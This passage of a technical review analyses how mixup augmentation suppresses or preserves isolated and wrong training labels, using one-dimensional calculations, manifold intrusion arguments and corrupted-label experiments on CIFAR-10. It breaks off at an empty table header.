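The first two rows are the functions h and g from the first section, and the broad one still has the lower mixup loss when all the pairs count. But the best plain triangle, with height 0.78, misses the middle label. (*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, a parabola that fits three observations exactly but doesn't minimise the mixup loss.) No function can have a loss below 0.049, which is the variance that remains because the segments give different labels at the same point.

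Suppose instead that the function must reach the middle label, and training can change only the width of the peak. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, studied this family on the same three points, shifted to −1, 0 and 1. If training blends only pairs with different labels, the best half-width is 1, which is the broad triangle. Blending the two outer points as well adds targets of the opposite label all along the line, and the half-width that minimises the squared loss falls to 0.75. (Sohn and colleagues got 0.875 because their loss for the outer pair is missing a factor of two.) A model that must fit a conflicting label therefore lowers its mixup loss by confining that label to a smaller region.

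### Why the behaviour changes at α = 1

With α = 2 the density of λ is 6λ(1 − λ), which is zero at both ends. The segment from 0 to 1 now has weight 6x(1 − x) at x, and the segment from 0 to 2 has weight 0.75x(2 − x). The average becomes

f*(x) = 8x(1 − x)/(10 − 9x).

This rises to about 0.46 near x = 0.76 and then falls to 0 as x approaches the middle point. A classifier that followed it would predict the label 0 everywhere on the line except at x = 1.

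For any α, the same calculation on the left half gives

f*(x) = x / (1 + ½ [(2 − x)/(4(1 − x))]^(α−1)).

The expression in square brackets grows without limit as x approaches 1. If α is above 1, its power also grows without limit and f* goes to 0. If α is below 1, the power goes to 0 and f* goes to 1. At α = 1 the power is always 1, which leaves 2x/3.

| α | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 | x = 0.99 | Limit at x = 1 |
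|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0 |

The value of α has little effect halfway along the segment but decides the outcome close to the middle point, because it controls how many blends land near the end of a segment. At a small distance t from a training point, the density of blends from a segment that ends there is proportional to t^(α−1). A segment that passes through the point has a finite, nonzero density there, because the point lies in its interior. When α is below 1, the density from the segments that end at the point grows without limit as t shrinks, so those segments dominate the average, and their targets approach the point's own label. When α is above 1, their density falls to zero, so only the targets of the segments passing through contribute to the average in the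 limit. At α = 1 both densities are finite, and the result depends on the number of segments of each kind and their lengths.

This holds in any number of dimensions for any training point that at least one segment passes through. No segment passes through a point at the end of a line, so f* approaches that point's label for every α.

The threshold, α = 1, falls within the range of values that people use. The usual ImageNet settings are below it, and so is the α of about 0.2 that cross-validation usually picks for mixup, according to *RegMixup* (2022). Zhang and colleagues used values at or above the threshold in their tests with corrupted labels. They expected larger values to make memorisation harder because the blends would lie further from the training examples. For points on a line, f* confirms this and shows that the effect on a training point's immediate surroundings changes abruptly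 at the threshold.

### One odd label among eleven points

At α = 1, the label that differs from the other two in the three-point example still has a 2/3 majority next to its point, but it can lose that majority when there are more points. One example has 11 points at the integers from −5 to 5, with label 1 at x = 0 and label 0 at the other points. Just to the right of x = 0, two groups of segments contribute.

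Five segments start at x = 0 and end at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Near x = 0 their targets are close to 1. Their weights are one over their lengths, which add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.283.

Twenty-five segments pass over x = 0 from one of the five points on the left to one of the five on the right. Their targets are 0. One of them has length 2, two have length 3, and so on, up to one of length 10, so their weights add up to

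1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5 + 5/6 + 4/7 + 3/8 + 2/9 + 1/10 = 4.819.

The limit of f* at x = 0 is therefore 2.283/(2.283 + 4.819) = 0.32. Except at x = 0 itself, the function predicts the label 0 throughout the neighbourhood of a training point whose label is 1. The same sums for other numbers of points, always with the odd label in the middle, give:

| Points | Segments ending at the odd point | Segments passing over it | Limit of f* | Widest useful spike (half-width) |
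|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.417 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 1.833 | 2.483 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 2.283 | 4.819 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 101 | 4.499 | 65.006 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The second and third columns are the sums of 1/L for segments on one side of the odd point. As the number of points n grows, the sum for segments ending at the odd point grows only logarithmically, while the sum for segments passing over it grows roughly in proportion to n. The odd label's share therefore shrinks towards zero.

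The last column shows how narrow a spike must be to lower the loss. The self-pair makes up 1/n² of all ordered pairs. A triangular spike of height h and width w on each side, which lifts the function from its limit to the label, reduces the loss from the self-pair by h²/n². It raises the loss from other pairs by 4Swh²/(3n²), where S is the total of the two sums. The reduction is larger when w is below 3/(4S). With points spaced one unit apart, the spike must be narrower than about a tenth of a unit on each side for 11 points, and about a hundredth for 101 points. A network that can't easily build such a narrow spike gets a lower loss by ignoring the label.

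How often self-pairs occur depends on the implementation. If training draws both members of each pair independently, as Chidambaram and colleagues assume, each pass through the training set contains one self-pair on average, regardless of the set's size. The usual method, shuffling within each batch, pairs an average of one example per batch with itself, or about 390 per pass through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Even then, a given image is paired with itself only about 1.6 times in 200 passes.

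The position of the odd label also matters. If it belongs to the second point from the left, f* approaches 0.34 from the left and 0.59 from the right, but equals 1 at the point itself. If it belongs to a point at the end of the line, the limit and the value are both 1.

With α = 0.2, f* returns to the middle label among the 11 points only near that point. It is about 0.90 at a distance of 0.01 and 0.59 at 0.1, and it drops below one half at about 0.15. A setting below the threshold therefore leaves the odd label a small region, which here extends about 15 per cent of the way to the next point on each side.

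Another way to protect the odd label is to blend only nearby points, which is what the method of Baena and colleagues, Local Mixup, does. Suppose training blends points on an evenly spaced line only if they are at most K positions apart, again with α = 1. The segments that end at the odd point contribute 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K on each side. Those that pass over it contribute K minus that same sum, so the total is simply K and the limit is

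(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)/K.

This is 1 for K = 1, 0.75 for K = 2, 0.52 for K = 4 and 0.46 for K = 5. An isolated label therefore keeps its majority as long as training doesn't blend points more than four positions apart. Baena and colleagues describe the choice of K as a trade-off between bias and variance. When the labels are pure noise, the variance of the optimal function at the training points shrinks as K grows, but genuine variation shrinks too. They prove the result for noise with equal weights for all segments. The formula with the correct weights has the same tendency, since each point's own label counts for less as K grows.

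### What a trained network does at the odd point

Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units on the three-point line, using cross-entropy and Adam. Without mixup, the network fitted all three points. With mixup, it gave the middle point's own label a probability of 0.844 for α = 1, 0.397 for α = 32 and 0.350 for α = 128. It therefore misclassified the middle point at the two larger values of α, while its predictions at the outer points were almost perfect. The probabilities given here are one minus those in the paper, which reports the probability of the outer points' label.

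None of these values equals f* at the middle point, which is 1 for every α, or its limit from the side, which is 2/3 for α = 1 and 0 for the others. This is expected, because the network is a continuous function that can't change arbitrarily fast. It has to give roughly the same output to the self-pair and to nearby blends, so its output at x = 1 should resemble an average over some neighbourhood. Chidambaram and colleagues defined f* using this same average, then let the neighbourhood's radius ε shrink to zero.

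For α = 1 this average is simple to work out. Within a distance ε of the middle point there is the self-pair, with a probability of 1/9 and label 1. There are blends of the middle point with an outer one, with a probability of 4ε/9 and an average label of 1 − ε/2. And there are blends of the two outer points, with a probability of 2ε/9 and label 0. The average label is

(1 + 4ε − 2ε²)/(1 + 6ε),

which equals the network's 0.844 when ε is 0.12. Using the same radius for the other two settings provides a check. With α = 32, blends of neighbouring points almost never come within 0.12 of the middle point, but about two thirds of the blends of the outer points do. The average is then 1/(1 + 2 × 0.67).

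| α | Network's probability for the odd label | Average over a radius of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 0.397 | 0.43 |
| 128 | 0.350 | 0.35 |

With a single radius, chosen to match the first row, the averages in the other two rows come close to what the network did. This is only one small network on three points, but it suggests that f* smoothed over a short distance predicts a network's behaviour better than f* itself. As α grows further, all the blends of the outer points concentrate at the midpoint. These blends are twice as common as the self-pair, so the average approaches 1/3 for any radius.

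Chidambaram and colleagues prove that f* fits every label. They also prove that, for any fixed radius ε, a large enough α makes the averaged function misclassify the middle point. The smoothing explains why these results only seem to conflict. The self-pair eventually dominates as ε shrinks with α fixed. If α grows while ε stays fixed, blends of the outer points collect inside the ball until they outnumber the self-pair, which happens at an α of about 15 for a radius of 0.12.

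Longer lines can fail at much lower values of α, because each self-pair becomes rarer. Chidambaram and colleagues trained the same kind of network on ten points with alternating labels, and it did not fit them even at α = 1. At the two middle points, f* gives the correct label only a narrow majority, with limits of 0.58 and 0.59. On the outer side of the second point from each end, the limit is 0.42, so the correct label is in the minority. But the ten-point result is weaker evidence than the three-point one, since ordinary training did not completely fit the alternating labels either, and part of the failure may come from the network's difficulty with a rapidly alternating function.

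### Wrong labels and correct but isolated ones

The formula for f* depends only on the positions of the training points, their labels and the distribution of λ, so it doesn't account for whether a label is correct. If the odd label among the 11 points is a mistake, a limit of 0.32 is desirable, because the function then predicts the right label everywhere except at that point. But if the middle point is a correctly labelled example of something rare, the same limit makes the function wrong about every new example nearby.

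If the two neighbours of the middle point also have the label 1, the limit at the middle point rises from 0.32 to 0.59, and the label keeps its majority. In a set of 101 points, however, the limit with three such adjacent examples is only 0.15. On a line, the limit depends on the group's share of all the segments passing by, including those between distant points, so a small group can lose its majority even when its members all have the same label.

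This matters because some memorisation may be useful. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that image and text datasets contain many rare and atypical examples, and that a model may have to memorise their labels to predict as accurately as the data allow. In that paper, a label counts as memorised if the model would be unlikely to predict it without having trained on that example. Correct labels on isolated examples can meet this definition, just as wrong labels do, so a method that suppresses all such memorisation will sometimes remove useful information.

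Something similar happens in datasets where a few classes have most of the examples. When training draws pairs at random, most blended labels consist mainly of the common classes, which makes the rare classes harder to learn. *Label-Occurrence-Balanced Mixup for Long-tailed Recognition* (2021) calls this label suppression and proposes drawing examples so that all classes occur about equally often in the blended labels. On the 11-point line, this would mean drawing the odd point more often. That would protect its label even if the label was wrong, so balancing is only a good idea when the rare labels are trustworthy.

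Ordinary training may not do much better on rare examples, even though it fits their labels. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) analyses a model in which some examples contain only a rare feature and random noise. Ordinary training fits those examples by memorising their noise and learns almost nothing about the feature, so it often misclassifies new examples with that feature. Suppressing the memorised labels would therefore do little harm to prediction in that setting.

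When training examples lie on a line, segments between other examples pass through every example except the two at the ends, so these conflicts are unavoidable. With images, a segment between two examples almost never passes through a third, so f* can approach every training label, including any that are wrong.

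## Why mixing should make isolated labels hard to fit, and when it does not

The line segment between two images almost never passes through another image, so a function can match every mixup target and still fit every training label, including random ones. The mixup loss alone therefore doesn't stop a model from memorising image labels. When a mixup network leaves wrong labels unfitted, the cause must be a limit on what the network can represent or what its training can find. A competing explanation is that blends collide with real examples. The evidence for this is good in data with few features but weak in images.

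### The argument, step by step

Zhang and colleagues offered the argument as a hypothesis. They expected interpolations between real examples to be easier to learn than interpolations involving random labels. For a cat photograph in CIFAR-10 that carries the label "ship", the full argument would be:

1. Ordinary training evaluates the network only at the photograph itself, so a narrow spike is enough to fit the label.
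2. Mixup also sets targets along the segments from that photograph to the other 49,999. On most of them the target for "ship" falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the spike has to become thousands of long, tapering ridges.
3. These ridges conflict with the targets on other segments, or there are too many of them for the network to fit.
4. The network therefore doesn't fit the wrong label.

A calculation on one segment shows how little a narrow spike achieves under mixup. Let t be the distance from the photograph as a share of the segment's length, so that the target for "ship" is 1 − t. Suppose the network's output falls from 1 at the photograph to 0 at t = w and stays at 0 from there on. With uniform λ, the squared loss on the segment is

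(1 − w)²w/3 + (1 − w)³/3 = (1 − w)²/3.

If the network ignores the odd label completely (w = 0), the mixup loss is 1/3. A peak that covers a hundredth of the segment lowers this loss by only 2 per cent, and one that covers a tenth lowers it by 19 per cent. Either peak would remove all the ordinary loss on the photograph, but the peak has to stretch all the way to the other image to remove the mixup loss. Narrow peaks lower the loss more at α = 0.2, because about a fifth of the blends on a segment then lie within a hundredth of its length from the photograph. This is consistent with the expectation that larger values of α hinder memorisation.

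So mixup does require long ridges. The doubtful claim is that they conflict with other targets or that the network can't produce them.

### Why the targets rarely conflict in high dimension

In d dimensions, a segment passes through a given point only if d − 1 independent conditions hold, and two segments cross only if d − 2 do. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution in three or more dimensions, both events have probability zero, except that segments meet at the examples they share, where their targets agree. Some continuous, piecewise-linear function therefore matches every mixup target, and a large enough ReLU network can compute it. This holds even if all the labels are random.

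Chidambaram and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the mixup-optimal function f*. Their condition is that no training example lies on a segment between two others if at least one of those two has a label different from its own. If a finite dataset meets this condition, then for any continuous distribution of λ, f* is continuous at each training example and gives that example's class a probability of 1. An isolated image that meets the condition keeps its label in the blends right next to it, whatever the value of α, unlike the oddly labelled point on the eleven-point line.

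The matching function can even be linear. For up to d + 1 examples in general position, where d is the input dimension (up to 3,073 examples for images of CIFAR-10's size), a linear function with a constant term can fit any set of labels exactly. Because the function is linear, its output on a blend of examples is the same blend of their labels, so its squared mixup loss is zero. It has memorised every label without any spikes, which shows that linear behaviour between training points is compatible with memorisation.

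Chidambaram and colleagues prove a related theorem about linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs. If there are many more dimensions than examples, mixup and ordinary training learn the same classifier, up to scale, with high probability. This holds even when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. But with 3,072 dimensions, the theorem covers only 70 examples.

CIFAR-10 has far more images than dimensions, but a few odd labels may still be cheap to store. Let a be the mislabelled photograph, with its pixels standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. A filter that computes a·x/‖a‖² outputs 1 on the photograph, and on a blend with another image b it outputs

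λ + (1 − λ)(a·b)/‖a‖².

If pixels were independent, the overlap (a·b)/‖a‖² would typically be about 1/√3072, or 0.018. The output would then be close to λ whatever the other image was, and this one filter would produce nearly all the ridges. But filters for different photographs interfere with one another. If their outputs add up, the interference becomes about as large as a filter's own response once there are roughly 3,000 wrong labels. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so in practice it would take fewer. This rough calculation suggests that each extra wrong label makes the others harder to store.

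### Tests on image datasets

Real images don't come from a smooth distribution, so near-collisions are still possible. Chidambaram and colleagues looked for them in a fifth of each training set. They generated one epoch of blends and measured how close any blend came to an image from a class other than the two it was made from. They used α = 1024, which puts about 95 per cent of mixing weights between 0.48 and 0.52.

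| Smallest distance from a blend to | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a training image | 11.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| a test image | 11.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |

Distances this large suggest standardised pixels, in which case two random CIFAR-10 images are about 78 apart. A mixup target can run from 0 to 1 between two typical images. To get from a blend's target to a conflicting label within 17.7 units, a network's output would have to be at most about four times as steep as that, and deep networks can be much steeper. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a blend conflicts with an original only if the two are much closer together than 1/L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest steepness it reaches.

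The check could have missed some conflicts. It covered only about 10,000 blends for CIFAR-10, out of 2.5 billion ordered pairs in the full training set. It also excluded examples from the two classes being blended, but a blend of a cat and a dog that matches another cat image creates a conflict too. With random labels, many close neighbours that share a class under the true labels would belong to different classes, so the smallest distance could fall.

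The same researchers trained a ResNet-18 on blends alone for 50 epochs. Even at α = 1024, its accuracy on the original training images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was within 1 per cent of that of a network trained on unmixed images. Images were rarely paired with themselves, so the network learned to classify tens of thousands of them from near-even blends.

All the labels in this experiment were correct, so the network could have predicted many of them from the other images. That explanation is less plausible for CIFAR-100, where a network trained without mixup gets about a quarter of unseen images wrong. If ordinary training fitted nearly the whole training set here, as it usually does, the mixup network must have fitted many labels that it would not have predicted from the other images.

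How can blends reveal the labels of images that the network never receives unblended? With three examples and exact midpoints, write x₁₂ for the midpoint of x₁ and x₂. Then

x₁ = x₁₂ + x₁₃ − x₂₃,

and the same formula recovers the label. If the three classes are cat, dog and ship, it gives (½, ½, 0) + (½, 0, ½) − (0, ½, ½) = (1, 0, 0), which is the cat. A network that was linear across this triangle would therefore reproduce the label of x₁ exactly, even if that label was wrong.

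The formula requires knowing which midpoint belongs to which pair, but Chidambaram and colleagues proved that if at least six points come from a distribution with a density, the unordered collection of their midpoints determines them with probability 1. The proof considers every way of assigning the midpoints to the wrong pairs. Each wrong assignment imposes so many linear equations on the points that the probability of satisfying them all is zero. The theorem establishes that the midpoints contain the information, but Chidambaram and colleagues leave open why gradient descent recovers it so quickly.

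Guo (2021), in *Midpoint Regularization*, extended midpoint training by letting the network learn a soft label for each midpoint. This cut classification error by up to 30 per cent in relative terms, so near-even blends are not harmful in themselves.

### What can still stop a network from memorising

A function that fits everything usually exists, so the fourth step of the argument can hold only if capacity, smoothness or training time limits what the network fits. In the experiments with corrupted labels, mixup networks leave most wrong labels unfitted, so at least one of these limits must matter in practice.

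The number of pairs suggests how much capacity memorisation might need. The two-layer construction that can fit any labels on CIFAR-10's images uses about 103,000 weights. Fitting one blend from each of the 1.25 billion distinct pairs in the same way would take 2.5 billion. This is a generous upper limit, since the linear function above fits all its blends with very few weights. Correct labels follow patterns that cover most pairs at once, but a wrong label must be stored separately, in a way that works with every image it is blended with, so a network of limited size should give up wrong labels first.

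Smoothness has a similar effect. If a network has to give similar outputs for similar images, the correctly labelled cats and their blends make it harder to fit a single cat labelled "ship". The mixup-optimal function does not have to be smooth in this way, but the small network on the three-point line behaved as if it averaged nearby targets.

Training time limits what the network can learn. In 200 epochs, mixup blends each CIFAR-10 image with fewer than 1 per cent of its possible partners. To match the targets for the remaining blends, the network has to recognise the mislabelled photograph when it is mixed with images it was never paired with in training. Ordinary training shows the network the same photograph 200 times, changed only by cropping and mirroring.

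On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that mixup helped most with larger networks and longer training. At 90 epochs, it lowered the test error of a ResNet-101 by 0.6 points, three times the gain for the smaller ResNet-50. This is consistent with blends taking more capacity and time to fit, but the experiments used correctly labelled data and did not measure memorisation.

### Manifold intrusion

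Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, attributed mixup's failures to collisions. They called the set of all valid inputs the data manifold and assumed that each valid input has exactly one correct label. Most blends of two images fall outside this set, where no correct label is defined and mixup can assign a linear target without conflict. A collision occurs when a blend falls on the manifold and its mixup label differs from the correct one. In their example from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an even blend of a 1 and a 5 looks like an 8, but its mixup label is half "1" and half "5".

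They called this manifold intrusion and proved that it rules out a perfect fit. A valid input must have a one-hot label and a blend of two classes has a mixed one, but no function can output both at the same point. The network therefore underfits, and they expected this to get worse when α is badly chosen. With the default α, mixup had a higher error than ordinary training on four of their eight datasets. On CIFAR-100 reduced to a fifth of its training images, for example, the error rose from 28.5 to 29.4 per cent.

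This account isn't limited to collisions with training examples, because the manifold includes every possible 8, not just those in the training set. The no-collinearity theorem doesn't refute it, because the theorem guarantees only that some function fits the training set and the blends, and that function may still be wrong about new digits. The distances to test images partly address this, but pixel distance is a poor measure of resemblance. A blend that looks like an 8 may be far from every 8 in the dataset and still activate the same features in the network.

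Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, trains two extra networks. One chooses a range of permitted mixing weights for each pair of images. The other, the intrusion discriminator, learns to tell blends from original images, and its loss steers the first network towards weights that produce recognisable blends. On CIFAR-10, AdaMixUp reduced the error from mixup's 4.24 per cent to 3.52 per cent. Removing the discriminator raised AdaMixUp's error to 3.83 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 20.97 to 24.75 per cent on CIFAR-100.

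The weights that AdaMixUp learned are hard to reconcile with the idea that strong blending fails because of collisions. On CIFAR-10 the average permitted range was 0.484 to 0.513, which lies within the range that α = 1024 mostly produces. On MNIST it was 0.497 to 0.507, so the typical blend was as even as the one that looks like an 8. These are averages, and the range for particular pairs could differ. Even blends are probably the easiest to distinguish from originals, so the discriminator would push the range towards them whether or not other blends collided with a third class.

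AdaMixUp also adds the ordinary loss on unblended images, which plain mixup lacks. Large values of α may do harm partly because the network almost never sees an unblended image, and the added loss would fix that. But it would also reward narrow spikes again, making it somewhat easier for the network to memorise.

### Relabelling blends and keeping them local

Sohn and colleagues give the clearest evidence of damage from intrusion. In their calculation for the three-point line, blending the two outer points moves the decision threshold from 1/2 to 7/16 (3/8 once the missing factor of two is included), and leaving that pair out moves it back.

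They then tried this exclusion on 38 real datasets with at most 20 features, dropping a blend if its nearest training example belonged to neither of the blended classes. Accuracy rose by more than 1 point on 24 of the datasets and stayed within 1 point on the other 14. With so few features, blends do land among the examples of other classes, and removing them helps.

Their own method, GenLabel, keeps such blends and changes their labels. It estimates the distribution of each class's inputs, for example with one Gaussian per class, and labels each blend with the probability of each class at that location. A blend of classes 1 and 3 that lands in the middle of class 2 gets a label close to "2". This should also weaken the effect of isolated wrong labels, because a single example barely changes the estimated distribution of a large class.

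Local Mixup, the method of Baena and colleagues, instead gives blends of distant images less weight in the loss. All three remedies lowered the error on CIFAR-10, in separate sets of experiments:

| Remedy | Ordinary training | Mixup | Mixup with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMixUp | 5.53% | 4.24% | 3.52% |
| GenLabel | 5.43% | 4.32% | 3.91% |
| Local Mixup | 4.98% | 4.13% | 4.03% |

The gain from Local Mixup is small but, over 100 runs, larger than its margin of error. But Baena and colleagues chose the strength of the weighting by test error, which favours their method. Strict versions, which forbade blends between distant images, did no better than mixup or even ordinary training. If collisions were the main problem in image data, these strict limits should have helped. Baena and colleagues suggest that some distant blends are useful regularisers even if others cause collisions,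 and they don't necessarily expect explicit contradictions in high dimensions.

GenLabel's gain doesn't have to come from fixing collisions either, because it also replaces the straight-line targets between two classes with S-shaped ones. In a separate test on 160 small datasets, Sohn and colleagues removed every intruding blend and compared the two shapes. Training on the S-shaped labels gave higher accuracy on 87 datasets and lower accuracy on 50.

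*Mixup Regularization* (2025) points out that blending a network's internal features instead of pixels may still cause intrusion, because the features may be badly arranged. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured the distance from blended CIFAR-100 features to the nearest example of an uninvolved class in the same batch. The distance was between 0.45 and 0.47 for all five mixup variants, so intrusion is unlikely to explain why some variants work better than others. The paper suggests that most blends fall in the empty space between classes.

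For text, *inversedMixup* (2026) turned blended embeddings back into sentences and checked their meaning by hand. Labels that didn't fit the sentence were common at every mixing ratio, and having a language model relabel the sentences improved results. But the method turns every blend into a sentence, even a blend that doesn't correspond to any real sentence, so it may create some of the mismatches it finds.

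### What would settle the disagreement

*A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) still lists manifold intrusion as an open problem. For images, researchers disagree about why a large α does harm. Guo and colleagues hold that blends contradict real data, so that no function can fit both. Chidambaram and colleagues hold that some functions can fit both and that trained networks come close to finding them.

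Their main experiments don't contradict each other, though, because Guo and colleagues reported error on new images and Chidambaram and colleagues reported accuracy on the training images. A network can fit its training set and still generalise worse. In long runs, the noise that blending adds to the labels may also worsen generalisation.

A controlled version of the exclusion test would separate the explanations. One network would train without the blends that land closest to a class neither original belongs to, with closeness measured both in pixels and in a network's features. Another would train without an equal number of other blends, matched for mixing weight and for the distance between the two originals. If only the first network improved, that would be strong evidence for intrusion. If both improved equally, the benefit would come from blending less. Sohn and colleagues ran the test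 on small datasets without the matched control.

The original images that a mixup network fails to fit would also help show why it fails. If intrusion is the cause, they should be the ones with conflicting blends nearby, and a wider network or longer training should help little unless it allows the output to change very sharply. If the cause is limited capacity or training time, the number of failures should fall steadily as both increase, and which images fail should depend little on nearby blends.

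The decisive experiment on memorisation would be to train mixup networks of increasing width, for increasing times, on a fixed set of images with random labels. A perfect fit is geometrically possible, so if the limits are capacity and training time, large enough networks should eventually reach it. Measuring linearity in the same networks, as Diaz-Rodriguez suggests, would also show whether a network can memorise random labels without losing its linear behaviour.

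## Experiments with wrong labels

Ordinary training fits nearly every random label in a CIFAR-10 training set. Mixup can leave about 95 per cent of them unlearned, but only with strong blending and a fairly short training run. Later experiments with longer runs, or with human labelling mistakes, found smaller benefits. Other measurements suggest that mixup networks still store a lot of information about individual images. Memorisation is not always harmful, since the only label for a rare kind of image may well be correct.

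### The original experiment

Zhang and colleagues replaced 20, 50 or 80 per cent of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones and left the test labels unchanged. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on each training set for 200 epochs (passes through the data). They compared ERM alone, dropout, mixup, and dropout combined with mixup. Dropout was then the leading method for learning from corrupted labels.

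The table gives the results in per cent. The best test error is the lowest at any point in training, and the training errors come from the last epoch.

| Labels randomised | Method | Best test error | Final test error | Training error, real labels | Training error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ERM | 12.7 | 16.6 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 20% | Dropout (0.7) | 8.8 | 10.4 | 5.26 | 83.55 |
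| 20% | Mixup (α = 8) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 2.27 | 86.32 |
| 20% | Both (α = 4, 0.1) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.92 | 85.02 |
| 50% | ERM | 18.8 | 44.6 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 50% | Dropout (0.8) | 14.1 | 15.5 | 12.71 | 86.98 |
| 50% | Mixup (α = 32) | 11.3 | 12.7 | 5.84 | 85.71 |
| 50% | Both (α = 8, 0.3) | 10.9 | 10.9 | 7.56 | 87.90 |
| 80% | ERM | 36.5 | 73.9 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 80% | Dropout (0.8) | 30.9 | 35.1 | 29.84 | 86.37 |
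| 80% | Mixup (α = 32) | 25.3 | 30.9 | 18.92 | 85.44 |
| 80% | Both (α = 8, 0.3) | 24.0 | 24.8 | 19.70 | 87.67 |

An error of 90 per cent on the random labels would mean that a network had not memorised any of them. The experiment followed an earlier study by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, who drew each random label uniformly from all ten classes, including the correct one. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes the labels in both studies this way. A label drawn like this is unrelated to its image, so a prediction that doesn't rely on memorising it will match it one time in ten.

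If a network memorises a share m of the random labels and matches the rest only by chance, its error on them is 0.9(1 − m). Mixup's 85.44 per cent at the highest noise level therefore gives m = 0.05, against 0.99 for ERM. (This assumes that Zhang and colleagues counted every redrawn label as random. If they counted only the labels that really changed, ignoring them would give an error of about 98 per cent, and mixup would have memorised about 13 per cent.)

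By the same formula, dropout memorised between 3 and 7 per cent, about as little as mixup. Mixup's lower test error must therefore have another source, and the training errors suggest that it came from fitting more of the real labels. At 80 per cent noise, dropout left 29.8 per cent of the real labels unfitted, while mixup left only 18.9 per cent. Mixup was more selective about which labels it fitted, as Zhang and colleagues had predicted.

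A tenth of the random labels are right by chance, so wrong labels make up 18, 45 and 72 per cent of the three training sets. ERM's final test errors are close to these shares, at 16.6, 44.6 and 73.9 per cent, as if the network had given each test image the label of one similar training image, right or wrong. A network that confined the wrong labels to very narrow spikes would have fitted them just as well without misclassifying so many test images. The memorised labels therefore seem to affect broad regions, which could explain how mixup hinders memorisation here even though its loss barely penalises narrow spikes.

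### Tuned settings and longer training

Zhang and colleagues chose the settings separately for each noise level. They tried α = 1, 2, 8 and 32 for mixup, four dropout probabilities, and a grid of combinations when using both methods. They don't describe a separate validation set, so they may have chosen settings by test error, which would favour the methods with settings to tune over plain ERM. Choosing among four values can hardly explain the 43-point gap between mixup and ERM, but it could affect the smaller differences between mixup and dropout.

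A bigger limitation is that the experiment used only large values of α. None was below 1, although the usual range on ImageNet is 0.1 to 0.4, and the largest, 32, performed best at two of the three noise levels. The result therefore doesn't show that mixup as usually applied resists memorisation.

At 80 per cent label noise, test error with mixup also rose from 25.3 per cent at the best epoch to 30.9 per cent at the last, which suggests that the network began to memorise the wrong labels late in training. With dropout added, the error rose only from 24.0 to 24.8 per cent.

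Arazo and colleagues trained the same kind of network with mixup for 300 epochs instead of 200, always with α = 32. Converted from accuracies to test errors, the two sets of mixup results are:

| Labels randomised | 200 epochs, best → final | 300 epochs, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9 → 6.4 | 4.4 → 7.7 |
| 50% | 11.3 → 12.7 | 12.9 → 22.4 |
| 80% | 25.3 → 30.9 | 28.4 → 53.3 |

The best errors are similar, but the final errors are much higher after the longer run. At 80 per cent noise, ERM's final error was 73.7 per cent, almost the same as before, so mixup's advantage shrank from 43 points to 20. The length of training alone doesn't explain the higher final errors. Long mixup training can raise test error even when all the labels are correct, but on correct labels the error of Arazo and colleagues' mixup network rose by only 0.1 points between its best epoch and its last.

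The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a likely reason for the difference. Both schedules cut it from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 epochs. The original experiment cut it again 50 epochs later, whereas Arazo and colleagues kept it at 0.01 for 150 epochs. Zhang and colleagues noticed that ERM starts to overfit corrupted labels once the learning rate is small, and Arazo and colleagues found that mixup resists wrong labels best while the rate is high. This supports the idea that limited training time is part of what stops a mixup network from memorising, since it memorises more with more time at a low learning rate.

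The pattern seen on CIFAR-10 also appears on other datasets. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels randomised, mixup's error rose from 42.7 to 53.4 per cent over the training run, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it rose from 58.3 to 68.9 per cent.

The row of mixup results in *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) adds no evidence, because all sixteen numbers match those of Arazo and colleagues and were evidently copied. The paper's own method uses mixup as one component. It treats examples with a high loss early in training as probably mislabelled and replaces their labels with the networks' own predictions before blending. Its final error at 80 per cent noise was 7.1 per cent, against 53.3 per cent for mixup alone, so identifying the wrong labels evidently helps far more than blending all examples alike.

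### Mistakes that people and search engines make

Mixup is well suited to random label errors because each wrong label is isolated among correctly labelled images. Real mistakes often follow a pattern. If annotators regularly mistake one kind of dog for a cat, many similar images share the same wrong label, and a network can learn it as it would any other regularity. Mixup should help less with these errors because it works by suppressing isolated labels.

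Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SelectMix*, tested both kinds of mistake. On CIFAR-10 they used the same number of epochs and learning-rate schedule as the original experiment. Their random labels were always wrong, so 40 per cent noise means 40 per cent of labels are false. They also used human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs from shopping websites. The table gives test errors in per cent, with the final error averaged over the last ten epochs.

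| Training labels | ERM, best → final | Mixup, best → final |
|---|---|---|
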